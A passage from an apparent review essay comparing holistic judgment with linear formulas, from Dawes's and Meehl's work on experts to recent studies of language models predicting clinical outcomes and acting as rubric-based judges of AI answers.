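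Two of the failures have clearer causes. The gain was .00 on each of four weather forecasting tasks, which covered temperature and precipitation. Kaufmann and colleagues put the average consistency of experts on weather tasks at .95, which left little inconsistency for bootstrapping to remove. The pathologists' overall severity ratings had almost no correlation with survival, and a linear model of those ratings did no better (a difference of −.01). Yet Dawes reports that a regression fitted to the survival times did find predictive value in the features the pathologists had coded. The pathologists had identified useful features but weighted them badly, and bootstrapping copies a judge's weights even when they are bad.

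Kaufmann and Wittmann prefer a larger estimate of the average gain, .23, which corrects for measurement error. This looks too high, because it matches the difference between the linear models' corrected correlation in the 2013 paper, .62, and people's uncorrected correlation, .39. Subtracting people's corrected correlation, .45, gives .17. One could argue against correcting for people's own unreliability, since bootstrapping is meant to remove it, but error in the recorded outcomes affects both correlations. Anyone choosing between an expert and a formula in practice would also face measurement error, so the uncorrected gain of .07 seems the better guide.

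How the cues are coded can also decide whether models beat judges. In a 1976 study, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for their linear models, and 77 percent of the officers beat their models. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had a few extreme values, and rebuilt the models. After this change, 72 percent of the models beat the officers. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

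### Why the weights matter so little

Early supporters of bootstrapping thought it worked by extracting an expert's good judgment from inconsistent behaviour. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by giving the cues random weights. They put all the cues on a common scale and fixed only the direction of each, so that a higher test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each of five earlier studies and also tried equal weights. The table gives correlations with the outcome.

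| Prediction | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
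| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the models of people, and equal weights did better than both in every study. Whatever people knew about the relative importance of the cues therefore added little accuracy in these studies. Knowing which cues to use, and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, was enough to do about as well as the models of people or better.

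Dawes uses the term "improper linear model" for any formula whose weights nobody has optimised. Such models work because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases in nearly the same order. Suppose the best formula counts one cue twice as much as another and correlates .70 with the outcome. If the two cues are uncorrelated, a formula that counts them equally correlates .95 with the best one, and its accuracy is .70 × .95, or .66. If the cues correlate .5 with each other, the equal-weight formula reaches .69, and if they correlate −.5, it drops to .61. The weights matter more when cases that are high on one cue tend to be low on the other, because their ranking then depends on which cue counts more.

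Adding up cues is also a good way to use weak evidence. If m cues each have an average correlation r̄ with the outcome and an average correlation ρ with one another, the correlation of their plain sum with the outcome is

m·r̄ / √(m + m(m − 1)·ρ)

If four cues each correlate .30 with the outcome and .20 with one another, their sum correlates .47 with the outcome. If the cues correlate .60 with one another, that figure drops to .36 because they largely repeat the same information. Strong overlap therefore makes the choice of weights less important, but it also makes each extra cue less useful.

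Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns, so Dawes says they need at least 15 or 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights. In the faculty-ratings study, which had 111 students and three cues, equal weights still predicted better, .48 to .38. (The admissions committee's figure of .19 is less reliable, since a change in its rating scale left only 23 students to compare.) By this rule, a rubric with 20 items would need 300 to 400 answers with known outcomes. Developers often write a separate rubric for each question, so they will rarely have that many, and setting the weights by hand loses less accuracy than it might seem.

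Sometimes there is no outcome to fit a formula to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. They wanted it to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three aims equally and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and injured them less. The city council accepted it. All but eight of the bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. Most of the benefit came from considering the questions separately. A rubric is more like this case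 than like parole prediction, because it states what people want from an answer and often has no later event to check against.

These results concern average agreement over many cases. If the nine rubric items in the earlier example varied equally and correlated .3 with one another, scores from the hand-set weights would correlate .97 with scores from equal weights. Either set of weights could still put individual pairs of answers in the wrong order.

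### When conditions change

A more flexible formula could also learn thresholds and combinations of cues, and with enough data it should beat a plain sum. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* why this advantage may not hold in a new setting.

Suppose a flexible model learns from one hospital's records that a combination of two test results adds 10 points to a patient's risk, beyond what a weighted sum of the two would predict. At a second hospital with different equipment, the combination adds only 4 points. The flexible model is off by 6 points there, while a linear model that ignores the combination is off by 4. If the combination added 6 points instead, the two errors would be swapped. The linear model has the smaller squared error if less than half of the learned effect carries over to the second hospital. Lin and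 colleagues prove this for cases where the two settings have the same mix of patients and the same underlying linear trend. Flexible models usually also estimate their extra patterns with some error, which raises this break-even point above one half.

Imperfect measurement also favours simple patterns, because it weakens the complicated parts of a relation more than the straight-line part in the recorded data. If a recorded cue has a correlation of .7 with the condition it stands for, and both follow a normal distribution, a straight-line effect of the condition keeps .7 of its strength in the data. A component with one bend keeps .49, and one with two bends keeps .34.

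The result is theoretical, includes no new comparison, and holds only under certain conditions. Leaving out a complicated pattern makes predictions worse if the pattern is stable, and the linear model also fails if the linear trend itself changes. Lin and colleagues also observe that the older research on experts shows the value of applying one procedure consistently, and that a nonlinear formula can be applied as consistently as a linear one.

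### Recht's argument

The lens model and Dawes's results explain why particular formulas beat particular people. Recht's claim that statistical rules win "almost by definition" is more general and rests on a short proof.

Both sides see the same record, x, for each person and predict an outcome, y, say 1 for a parolee who stays out of trouble and 0 for one who doesn't. A scoring function S(p, y), chosen in advance, gives the score for predicting p when the outcome is y, and the side with the better average score wins.

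Now put everyone with an identical record into the same group. A method that uses only the record must make the same prediction for the whole group. If a group contains nₓ of the N people and a share qₓ of them turn out well, the average score is the sum over all groups of

(nₓ / N) · [qₓ·S(p, 1) + (1 − qₓ)·S(p, 0)]

Each group contributes its own term, so the best prediction for a group depends only on the scoring function and on qₓ, the group's success rate. A person can estimate that rate by counting past cases, provided the future resembles the past.

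Suppose 70 of 100 parolees with the same record will succeed. If the score is the share of correct predictions, the best policy is to predict success for all 100 and be right 70 times. An expert who tries to pick out the 30 failures using only the record will be right about 58 times (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the score is the squared error of a stated probability, the best prediction is 0.7 for everyone. In both cases the score determines the best prediction, which Recht calls metrical determinism.

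"Almost by definition" is a little too strong, though, because the proof concerns the best possible rule, which requires knowing every group's success rate. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow more than two million different records, and he had at most a few thousand men, so most groups would have been empty. Any real formula therefore has to simplify, and simplified formulas can be bad. They tend to do well for the reasons Dawes gives, which are not part of Recht's proof. The proof does show that no one who uses only the record can do better than the best rule, but not that experts do much worse. The evidence for that comes from studies like those behind the lens model.

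The ceiling also applies to language models, because a model that reads the record and always returns the same prediction for the same text counts as a rule in the proof. Recht's argument therefore favours statistical methods over unaided intuition, but it is not a reason to prefer a weighted sum to a well-calibrated language model.

### The broken leg

In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but now has a broken leg. An actuarial table still gives a 90 percent chance that he will go this Friday, while a clinician who knows about the leg correctly puts the chance near zero.

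The case doesn't refute Recht's argument, because the clinician has a fact that isn't in the table. If the table had a column for broken legs, the success rate for people with broken legs would be near zero, and the table would give the same answer as the clinician. But nobody can list every such fact in advance, and many are so rare that there are no past cases to count.

Meehl's test is to count how often the clinician's exceptions are right. When predictions are scored by the number correct, each exception gains or loses one correct prediction, so exceptions raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Suppose Glotz is housebound on 10 Fridays out of 1,000. A clinician who overrides the table on just those 10 raises accuracy from 90 to 91 percent. A clinician who catches the same 10 but also overrides the table on 40 others, because of a cough or a tired voice that means nothing,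 lowers accuracy to about 88 percent.

Even perfect detection of broken legs adds only one percentage point to the score here, because the score is an average and broken legs are rare. Averaging seems fair for predicting trips to the cinema, but it would be a poor way to score a system that checks medical answers, where one dangerous answer in a thousand may matter more than the other 999. The scoring function can allow for this. If missing a dangerous answer is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to flag any answer with more than about a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous. The mathematics works as before, but someone has to choose the ratio, and the best rule depends on it.

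A rubric can miss a broken leg in the same way. An answer to the bicarbonate question could meet all seven items and also recommend a harmful second drug that no item mentions. A judge giving a holistic verdict could take the drug into account, but the weighted sum would still be a perfect score. Adding an item for serious errors that the other items don't cover would partly fix this. It would also record the judge's exceptions, so people could count how many were right, as Meehl wanted.

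### The premises applied to a language-model judge

These explanations assume that the formula and the expert have the same data, the outcomes eventually become known, the expert's judgments are noisy, the population is stable, and the cues are informative. These assumptions differ in how well they fit a language-model judge.

The judge and the formula usually have different data, since only the judge reads the whole answer. Extra information often did little for human experts, but Karelaia and Hogarth's data suggest it helps more when people have to find or infer the cues themselves. C averaged .13 in those tasks and .03 in tasks where researchers supplied the cue values. Reading a whole answer is more like the first kind of task. Giving the holistic judge only the marks would make the data equal, but it would test a weaker judge than the one developers would use.

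Some tasks have known outcomes, but for an explanation or a piece of advice there may only be other people's ratings. Hand-set and equal weights are attractive for rubrics mainly because they can be chosen without outcomes. But without outcomes nobody can check whether the formula is more accurate than the holistic verdict, so the case for it has to rest on analogy with fields where someone has checked.

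The premise that the judge is noisy is the most doubtful of the five. How much language models' verdicts vary in practice has to be measured, but developers can remove random variation without a rubric by switching off random sampling or averaging ten ratings of the same answer. The table above shows that if a judge's Rs were .95, a linear model of it would gain only about .03, and a C of .14 would cancel that gain. The judge would then be in much the same position as the weather forecasters. A repeatable judge can still react to irrelevant wording. A formula helps with that only if the wording doesn't change the marks, because it can't remove errors already in the cues.

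Stability is hard to rely on even without training. Recht points out that statistical rules lose accuracy as populations change and that technology companies constantly retrain theirs, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. During training, the assumption of stability is false. A language model's overall rating can depend on complicated patterns that don't carry over to new kinds of answers, but Lin and colleagues' result favours a plain sum only if those patterns are what changes. A sum is just as vulnerable if the simple link between meeting an item and being a good answer weakens.

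The premise that the cues are informative holds best. Rubric writers choose items that bear on the question and word them so that meeting an item counts in the answer's favour, the two steps Dawes found most important. Some items will still be useless, such as one that every answer meets. Dawes also requires each cue to count in the same direction whatever the values of the others, which rubric items don't always do. A clear and confident rationale improves an answer that recommends the right dose of bicarbonate but makes a wrong dose more persuasive, and the sum gives credit for the rationale in both cases.

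## Language models tested against recorded outcomes

Meehl's comparison carries over to language models almost unchanged. Researchers give a language model the record of a past case, ask it what happened next, and compare its answer and a statistical model's prediction with the recorded outcome, such as a death or a confirmed diagnosis. Most of these studies come from medicine, and the statistical model is usually more accurate. But it has nearly always been trained on hundreds or thousands of past cases with known outcomes, while the language model has usually seen none of them. The statistical model's advantage may therefore have little to do with using a fixed formula.

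### Children with suspected appendicitis

In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026), a language model collects the cues and a trained classifier combines them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, reads a narrative about a child with abdominal pain and fills in a form with 36 entries, including symptoms, blood values and ultrasound findings. A validator then marks impossible values as missing, such as a body temperature above 42 °C, but it can't catch a wrong value that looks plausible. The classifier, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to estimate the risk of appendicitis.

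The data came from two German hospitals. The researchers trained the classifier on data from 580 children in Regensburg, then tested the system on 202 others there and 301 in Düsseldorf. Both hospitals had released tables rather than notes, so the researchers put each child's values into a template and had Llama rewrite it as a first-person story. In a check of 31 stories, about 3 percent of the facts were wrong or missing. Several language models also read the stories and answered yes or no directly.

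| | Correct, Regensburg | Missed (of 86) | False alarms (of 116) | Correct, Düsseldorf | Missed (of 230) | False alarms (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with classifier | 85.1% | 2 | 28 | 80.7% | 15 | 43 |
| o3-pro | 75.2% | 7 | 43 | 72.4% | 67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 17 | 34 | 70.8% | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% | 36 | 26 | 70.4% | 76 | 13 |
| Llama alone | 66.3% | 21 | 47 | 70.8% | 57 | 31 |

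The classifier clearly beat the language models in Regensburg. The Düsseldorf result is harder to interpret because 76.4 percent of the children there had appendicitis, so diagnosing it in every child would have beaten every language model in the table. The classifier did slightly better than that, but it raised false alarms for 43 of the 71 children without appendicitis, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5. If detecting the disease and ruling it out count equally, GPT-5.5 scores 76 percent and the classifier 66 percent. As with the medical rules that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, much of the difference comes from the threshold, which here favours detecting the disease.

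Bateni and Abdolali also swapped the two halves of each story and had Llama rewrite it again. GPT-5.5 fell to 62.4 percent in Regensburg but rose to 79.7 percent in Düsseldorf, where it and o3-pro (79.4) overtook the system (76.4). The new wording may explain some of these shifts, but swings of 9 and 12 points in opposite directions suggest that the verdict depended heavily on how the facts were presented.

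Extraction also lowered accuracy. XGBoost was right 89.5 percent of the time when it used the original Regensburg tables, about four points more than when it used forms that Llama had filled in from stories. With extraction, false alarms rose from 20 to 28 and missed cases from one to two. Some of that loss comes from errors in the rewriting, but real notes, with their abbreviations and typing mistakes, would probably be harder to read. The loss in Düsseldorf is unknown because the system's published results there are identical to those of a different classifier working from the original tables. This may be a copying error, and it makes the Düsseldorf comparison less reliable.

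The system ranked patients better than it estimated their risk. The AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.98 in Regensburg and 0.80 in Düsseldorf. But the system's stated risks differed from observed rates by an average of 17 percentage points in Regensburg, where they were too high, and 10 points in Düsseldorf, where they were too extreme. Rescaling reduced the gaps to 4 and 3 points, though Bateni and Abdolali fitted and tested the rescaling on the same patients. The language models answered only yes or no, so nobody can compare their calibration.

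One of the 36 entries is the length of the hospital stay, which a doctor can't know when deciding whether to operate. The system would probably be less accurate in an emergency department.

### Deaths after heart failure

*Is Clinical Text Enough?* (El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2,254 hospital stays for heart failure in Paris. About 11 percent of the patients died within three months of discharge. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, predicted these deaths from 41 variables with an AUC of 0.79. The study gave three language models the same variables and required an output of 0 for survival or 1 for death.

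The language models predicted deaths poorly. The regression scored 0.38 on F1, which combines the share of deaths caught with the share of death predictions that were right. Predicting death for every patient would score 0.20, and no language model beat that when given the variables. Mistral predicted that everyone would survive, while MedGemma caught 99 percent of the deaths by predicting death for almost everyone. Turning the variables into sentences didn't help, except that Mistral no longer gave everyone the same answer. The models did a little better with the doctors' notes, scoring between 0.22 and 0.26.

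These were small models, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, and the prompt did not mention that only one patient in nine dies. A model with some ability to rank patients by risk could still do badly if it had no basis for choosing a cutoff. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and Barrett, 2026) reports a similar result. A linear model could recover patients' risk from the language models' internal representations with an AUC of about 0.83, on a par with conventional classifiers. But when the relative costs of missed cases and false alarms changed, only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording adjusted their decisions correctly. The models usually failed to combine the information they had about risk and cost into a sensible decision.

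Larger models do much better on some clinical predictions. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved F1 scores of 87 to 97 out of 100 when predicting death and sudden deterioration. However, its experiment compares two ways of supplying the models with evidence and doesn't test them against a formula. The clearest case of frontier models beating a trained classifier is still the test on the reordered Düsseldorf stories, where the classifier did no better than giving everyone the diagnosis.

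### Founders and reoffenders

Outside medicine, *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026) predicts which startup founders will succeed, using a version of the F1 score that weights precision above recall. A language model reading the profiles scored 0.13, and a trained model with 28 features scored 0.30. A single rule based on whether the founder had previously sold a company or taken one public scored 0.29, while an earlier trained model with 23 features scored 0.22. Most of the advantage over the language model therefore came from one well-chosen cue, and adding features extracted by a language model made no clear difference.

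*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of 4,500 founder profiles, 59 percent of the founders GPT-5 picked were successful. Its score on the same measure was only 0.16, which implies that it found about 4 percent of the successful founders. Its picks were mostly right, but it made very few, so this too may be a threshold problem.

The evidence on reoffending is thinner. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) lists results for four older commercial models on 100 cases, and none was right more than 71 percent of the time. Giving the same answer in every case would apparently have been as accurate, and some of the models seem to have done that. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to the facts already on record, but those facts were poor predictors.

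Language models were more useful when they read material that a formula couldn't otherwise use. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used a language model to convert residents' text exchanges into numbers, then put those numbers into a regression. The AUC was 23 percent higher for women and 29 percent higher for men than with background facts alone. But text doesn't always contain that much useful information. In *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (2026), no transformer (the type of network behind language models) predicted depressive symptoms from childhood essays better than six covariates did. Some of the language models rated the essays without training. A regression fitted to known outcomes turned their ratings into risks, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain their failure.

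### What the statistical model gains from outcomes

A statistical model could do better because it learned from local outcomes, used better cues, or combined the cues by a fixed rule. The appendicitis study can't separate these explanations. Llama did the reading in both arms, but adding the classifier introduced both 580 known diagnoses and a new way of combining the evidence.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) shows the value of outcomes more clearly. It presents AgentScore, a method for building medical checklists. GPT-5 proposes yes-or-no rules, and a program tests them on patient data and discards those that predict poorly or overlap too much. A second model call removes rules that make no medical sense, and a third assembles a short list in which each rule is worth one point. The program then chooses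 the cutoff score. The language model receives summary statistics but no individual records.

One of these checklists, for patients with cystic fibrosis, has four rules, and two points mean high risk. One rule gives a point for lung function at or below 50 percent of the predicted value, and another gives a point for 30 percent or below. A patient at 25 percent gets both points, so the list gives extra weight to severe illness even though every rule counts equally.

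Across eight prediction tasks, the checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, against 0.72 for logistic regression, in line with Dawes's results on equal weights. When a language model wrote the checklist without testing rules on data or revising the list, the average fell to 0.59. The drop suggests how much accuracy a plausible checklist can lose when nobody checks it against outcomes, and developers usually write rubrics without that check. It is not evidence about holistic judgment, because the model in that version never made direct predictions about individual patients.

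Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, separately varied the number of known outcomes and the cues given to a classifier. They used 15 prediction tasks based on Stanford patient records and trained the same kind of simple classifier on different versions of each record. Classifiers trained on the raw records had an AUC of about 0.61 with 20 known outcomes per task and about 0.70 with all available outcomes. When a language model first sorted each record into a fixed template of relevant facts, the AUCs were 0.65 and 0.76. When it instead wrote a free-form summary that included its own interpretation, they were 0.70 and 0.77.

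More outcomes added roughly 0.07 to 0.11, and better-organised cues added 0.04 to 0.09. Removing the interpretation from the summaries lowered accuracy when outcomes were scarce but made almost no difference when they were plentiful. The language model's general medical knowledge seems to have partly made up for missing local data.

### What changes with the cues

The choice of cues also matters when a language model combines them without task-specific training. In *From Many to Meaningful* (2026), Mistral screened patients for kidney disease with an AUC of 0.82 when given every recorded feature and 0.93 when given only those selected on clinical grounds. This looks like the dilution that Meijer and colleagues describe in people, where weak information reduces the influence of strong information. But the effect depends on the prompt. In *LLM4CKD* (2026), the selected features raised GPT-4o-mini's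 accuracy from 0.70 to 0.77 when presented as a list and lowered it from 0.75 to 0.70 when presented as prose.

Restricting the cues can also lose information. ClinStructor, from K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), turns a hospital admission note into answers to 50 fixed questions. A language model proposed 20 questions for each of 1,000 notes, and the researchers merged duplicates and kept the 50 with the most support. The model then answered those 50 questions for every patient, and a smaller language model learned from about 7,000 cases to predict death in intensive care. With one family of models, the best AUC from the answers was 0.860, compared with 0.889 for models trained on the full notes. With another family, the figures were 0.869 and 0.882.

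Both arms learned from the same outcomes, so the loss of one to three points comes from replacing the note with the answers. Between 40 and 50 percent of the answers were "N/A". Some of the lost information may have been undesirable, since notes can contain a patient's race or phrases that reveal the outcome. ClinStructor uses a trained language model to combine the answers, and nobody can state how much each answer counts, so it doesn't test a formula.

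### The missing test of the combination rule

None of these studies isolates the effect of the combination rule. To do so, a study would need the same language model to mark a set of cues and give an overall prediction from those marks, and a fixed formula to combine the same marks. Neither the model nor the formula could learn from the outcomes, which would be used only to score their predictions.

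Bateni and Abdolali compare two formulas that had the same cues and the same training cases. Given the original tables, XGBoost was right for 89.5 percent of the Regensburg children and logistic regression for 78.5 percent. This 11-point gap shrank to 3 points in Düsseldorf. Lin and colleagues' theory allows for such a change, because it allows complicated relations between cues to carry over poorly to a new setting. The two thresholds may also have contributed.

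Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, come closest to running the missing test. They invented 20,000 patients with random values for 20 risk factors and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They then reproduced each model's estimates with a linear regression. Psychologists call this method bootstrapping when the estimates come from a human expert.

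The researchers tested the three regressions on 357,113 real people in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study, of whom 6.4 percent had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The regressions scored between 0.732 and 0.740 on the C-index, a measure similar to the AUC for events over time, compared with 0.726 and 0.720 for two standard risk scores. The regressions were not trained on any outcomes, although they used more risk factors than the standard scores. The weights again mattered little for accuracy. Waist-hip ratio had nine times as much weight in Claude's regression as in GPT-4's, yet their C-indexes differed by only 0.004.

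Han and colleagues compare the regressions with the standard scores, but not with the language models' own estimates for the same people. So they show that a linear copy of a language model can predict well, but not that it predicts better than the original. The copy also preserves the original's mistakes. In a separate experiment on kidney function, GPT-4's estimates were 15 percent higher for Black patients than for white patients with the same age, sex and blood value, and Claude's were 23 percent higher. Medicine has abandoned this adjustment for race. A regression at least expresses such an error as a coefficient, which someone can remove.

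### When the outcome is missing or late

Hospitals usually know within days whether a child had appendicitis. The heart-failure study needed three months of follow-up, and the Biobank study needed ten years. In AI oversight, software tests can provide an outcome in minutes, but advice and explanations often have no later outcome to check. They also often lack the short list of possible outcomes that, according to Recht, Meehl's finding requires.

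Late outcomes are also a problem during training, because the policy that wrote an answer may have changed by the time the outcome arrives. A formula fitted to the policy's old answers may not suit its new ones.

Learning from local outcomes is the best-supported of the three explanations, and a hand-written rubric lacks this advantage. Developers could recover some of it by having experts thoroughly check a small sample of outputs. In Demirel and colleagues' study, 20 known outcomes per task and a language model's interpretation were enough for an AUC of 0.70. For most tasks, though, developers rely on human ratings, which are usually holistic verdicts themselves, and a judge that agrees with the raters may share their mistakes.

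## Language-model judges tested against human ratings

When no later event shows whether an answer was good, researchers usually test a judge by how well it agrees with people. They use a fixed set of answers and don't train a policy on the scores. Many studies make three changes at once. They add a rubric, have the judge mark its items one at a time, and combine the marks with a formula. This makes it hard to tell which change helped.

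### Adding a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues tested how adding a rubric affects a judge's accuracy. They took 3,027 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, each with an ideal answer that clinicians had approved. OpenAI's o3 model then wrote a worse version of each answer, for instance by removing a safety warning or replacing a specific dose with vague advice, and people screened the results. Judges of several sizes rated both versions from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric for that prompt. A judge succeeded on a pair if it rated the original higher.

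The rubric raised the success rate of judges of every size, and the smallest judges gained the most. The judges did their own weighing both with and without the rubric, so the gain can't have come from a formula.

The test probably favoured rubrics, though. Tied scores apparently counted as failures, so the rubric may have helped partly by breaking ties. The most helpful rubrics also came from a model that had seen a reference answer. If that reference was the clinician-approved answer, the rubric described the answer that was supposed to win. Rubrics written without a reference helped less, but were still better than no rubric. o3 also introduced the kinds of faults that rubric items usually cover, such as missing information, whereas answers from two different models may differ in ways that no item mentions.

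*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges and found that checklists helped less reliably. GPT-4o wrote six kinds of checklist, which differed in length and detail. The judge marked each item and then gave its own verdict, so the aggregation was again implicit. On 885 pairs of answers, six of the eight judges were least accurate without a checklist. On 250 answers that experts had rated from 1 to 5, half of the judges agreed least with the experts when they used the most basic kind of checklist, less than when they used none.

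The researchers also tried using a checklist only when a judge's ten repeated verdicts disagreed too much. This made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type for the pairs, and in none of the 48 for the ratings. The human labels may explain part of the contrast, because a judge can't agree closely with people who disagree among themselves. People agreed on more than 90 percent of the pairs, but the experts' 1-to-5 ratings correlated only .35 with one another on the easier prompts and .52 on the harder ones.

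### The quality of the rubric

A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared judges on six sets of answer pairs for which people had stated a preference. One condition used no rubric, and another used a rubric that a model wrote in a single step from the question. A third used the paper's own method, which breaks broad qualities into narrower items, discards items that don't fit the task, and tries the rest on six sample answers with two judges before keeping them. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the answer people preferred.

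| Set of answer pairs | No rubric | One-step rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.1 | 58.6 | 64.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 61.2 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| RewardBench, chat | 87.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.1 | 64.5 | 68.2 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 52.9 | 56.3 | 55.6 |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 79.8 | 80.3 | 85.6 |

The one-step rubric lowered accuracy on three of the six sets. Adding either kind of rubric probably also changed how the verdict was formed, since the refined rubrics use a weighted sum, so comparing the two kinds of rubric gives better evidence about rubric quality. The refined rubric did better than the one-step rubric on five sets, by up to 7 points.

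*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap on RubricBench, another set of answer pairs. With every rubric item weighted equally, three recent judges chose the preferred answer 78 to 80 percent of the time using rubrics that people had checked, but 50 to 56 percent of the time using rubrics that a model had written. Chance is 50 percent. The judges and the formula were the same in both cases. On a set of research questions, switching to model-written rubrics lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points.

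Clarifying a rubric's wording may make model judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to human raters. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave the same rubrics to five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found the clauses on which they disagreed most. A model then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human ratings. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from .58 to .65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with expert raters did not detectably change (difference −.007, confidence interval −.037 to .021). Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen clauses had little effect on agreement among the judges, so the clauses chosen for rewriting were the ones that divided them. The new wording presumably gave the judges a shared reading that was no closer to the experts' reading than before.

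The rewritten rubrics produced no clear gain of either kind on medical conversations or casual dialogue. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before collecting any judgments, which makes these null results more credible than most.

### Marking items together or one at a time

A language-model judge can score the items of a rubric in separate requests or all in one. The usual argument for separate requests is that they guard against the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of one quality spreads to the others. Psychologists documented this effect in human raters a century ago. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software package for rubric scoring, makes separate requests by default to guard against it.

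Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) later tested both modes in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They used three low-cost judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on nine sets of texts with human labels, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot dialogues. Each judge produced about 5,000 marks in each mode. The judges always gave one mark per item, so the comparison is about how they read the rubric and doesn't involve a formula.

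The mode usually made little difference. Of the 27 comparisons between a judge's two runs, 16 were equivalent to within five percentage points, seven were inconclusive and four showed a difference. Reading the whole rubric raised accuracy on the essays by about 6 points for both Luna and Gemini. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on assistant replies. Only the two essay gains clearly remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without the essays, no judge's overall accuracy changed by more than 1.2 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

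The gains on the essays seem to come as much from less severe marking as from better reading. Luna's marks averaged 1.28 levels below the human labels on a five-level scale when it marked the traits one at a time, and 1.05 levels below when it used the whole rubric. Even with the whole rubric, it matched the human label exactly only 20 percent of the time, while individual human raters matched their colleagues' average 51 percent of the time.

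Separate marking needed nearly five times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, because the judge writes an explanation for every item in either mode. Meehl's argument about cost is therefore a weaker objection to mechanical aggregation than the number of requests suggests, although a single overall rating would probably be cheaper than either mode.

The study also found that the judges were inconsistent. Rao and Callison-Burch sent a tenth of the whole-rubric requests a second time, with identical wording. Gemini changed 7.4 percent of its marks and DeepSeek 12.1 percent, even though both ran at temperature 0, which is meant to switch off random sampling. These models are therefore less inconsistent than human experts, but they still have some of the inconsistency that gave formulas much of their advantage over those experts.

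### Breaking up the answer or the standard

A judge can also make its own list. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference text fully supported an answer, partly supported it or didn't support it. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as only partly supported. In one design, the judge listed the claims in the answer and checked each against the reference. In another, it listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer covered them. In a third, it used a general rubric and was told not to break up the answer. The judge gave the final verdict itself in all three designs.

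The results depended on which text the judge split into claims. When answers contained only half of the reference's material, GPT-4.1 marked 16 percent of them as incomplete by listing the answer's claims, about 47 percent with the general rubric and 87 percent by listing the reference's claims. Listing the answer's claims worked poorly here because the list can't show what the answer leaves out. On common misconceptions, where the task was to spot a false statement, listing the answer's claims was at least as accurate as the general rubric for all four judges and significantly more accurate for two.

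A rubric written from a reference answer is most like the second design. It should be good at catching omissions but worse at catching false additions, such as a harmful second drug added to the bicarbonate answer. A judge could combine the two lists, but Zhang's combined version did worse than the reference list alone on the incomplete answers and used more text.

### Scoring essays as a whole or by trait

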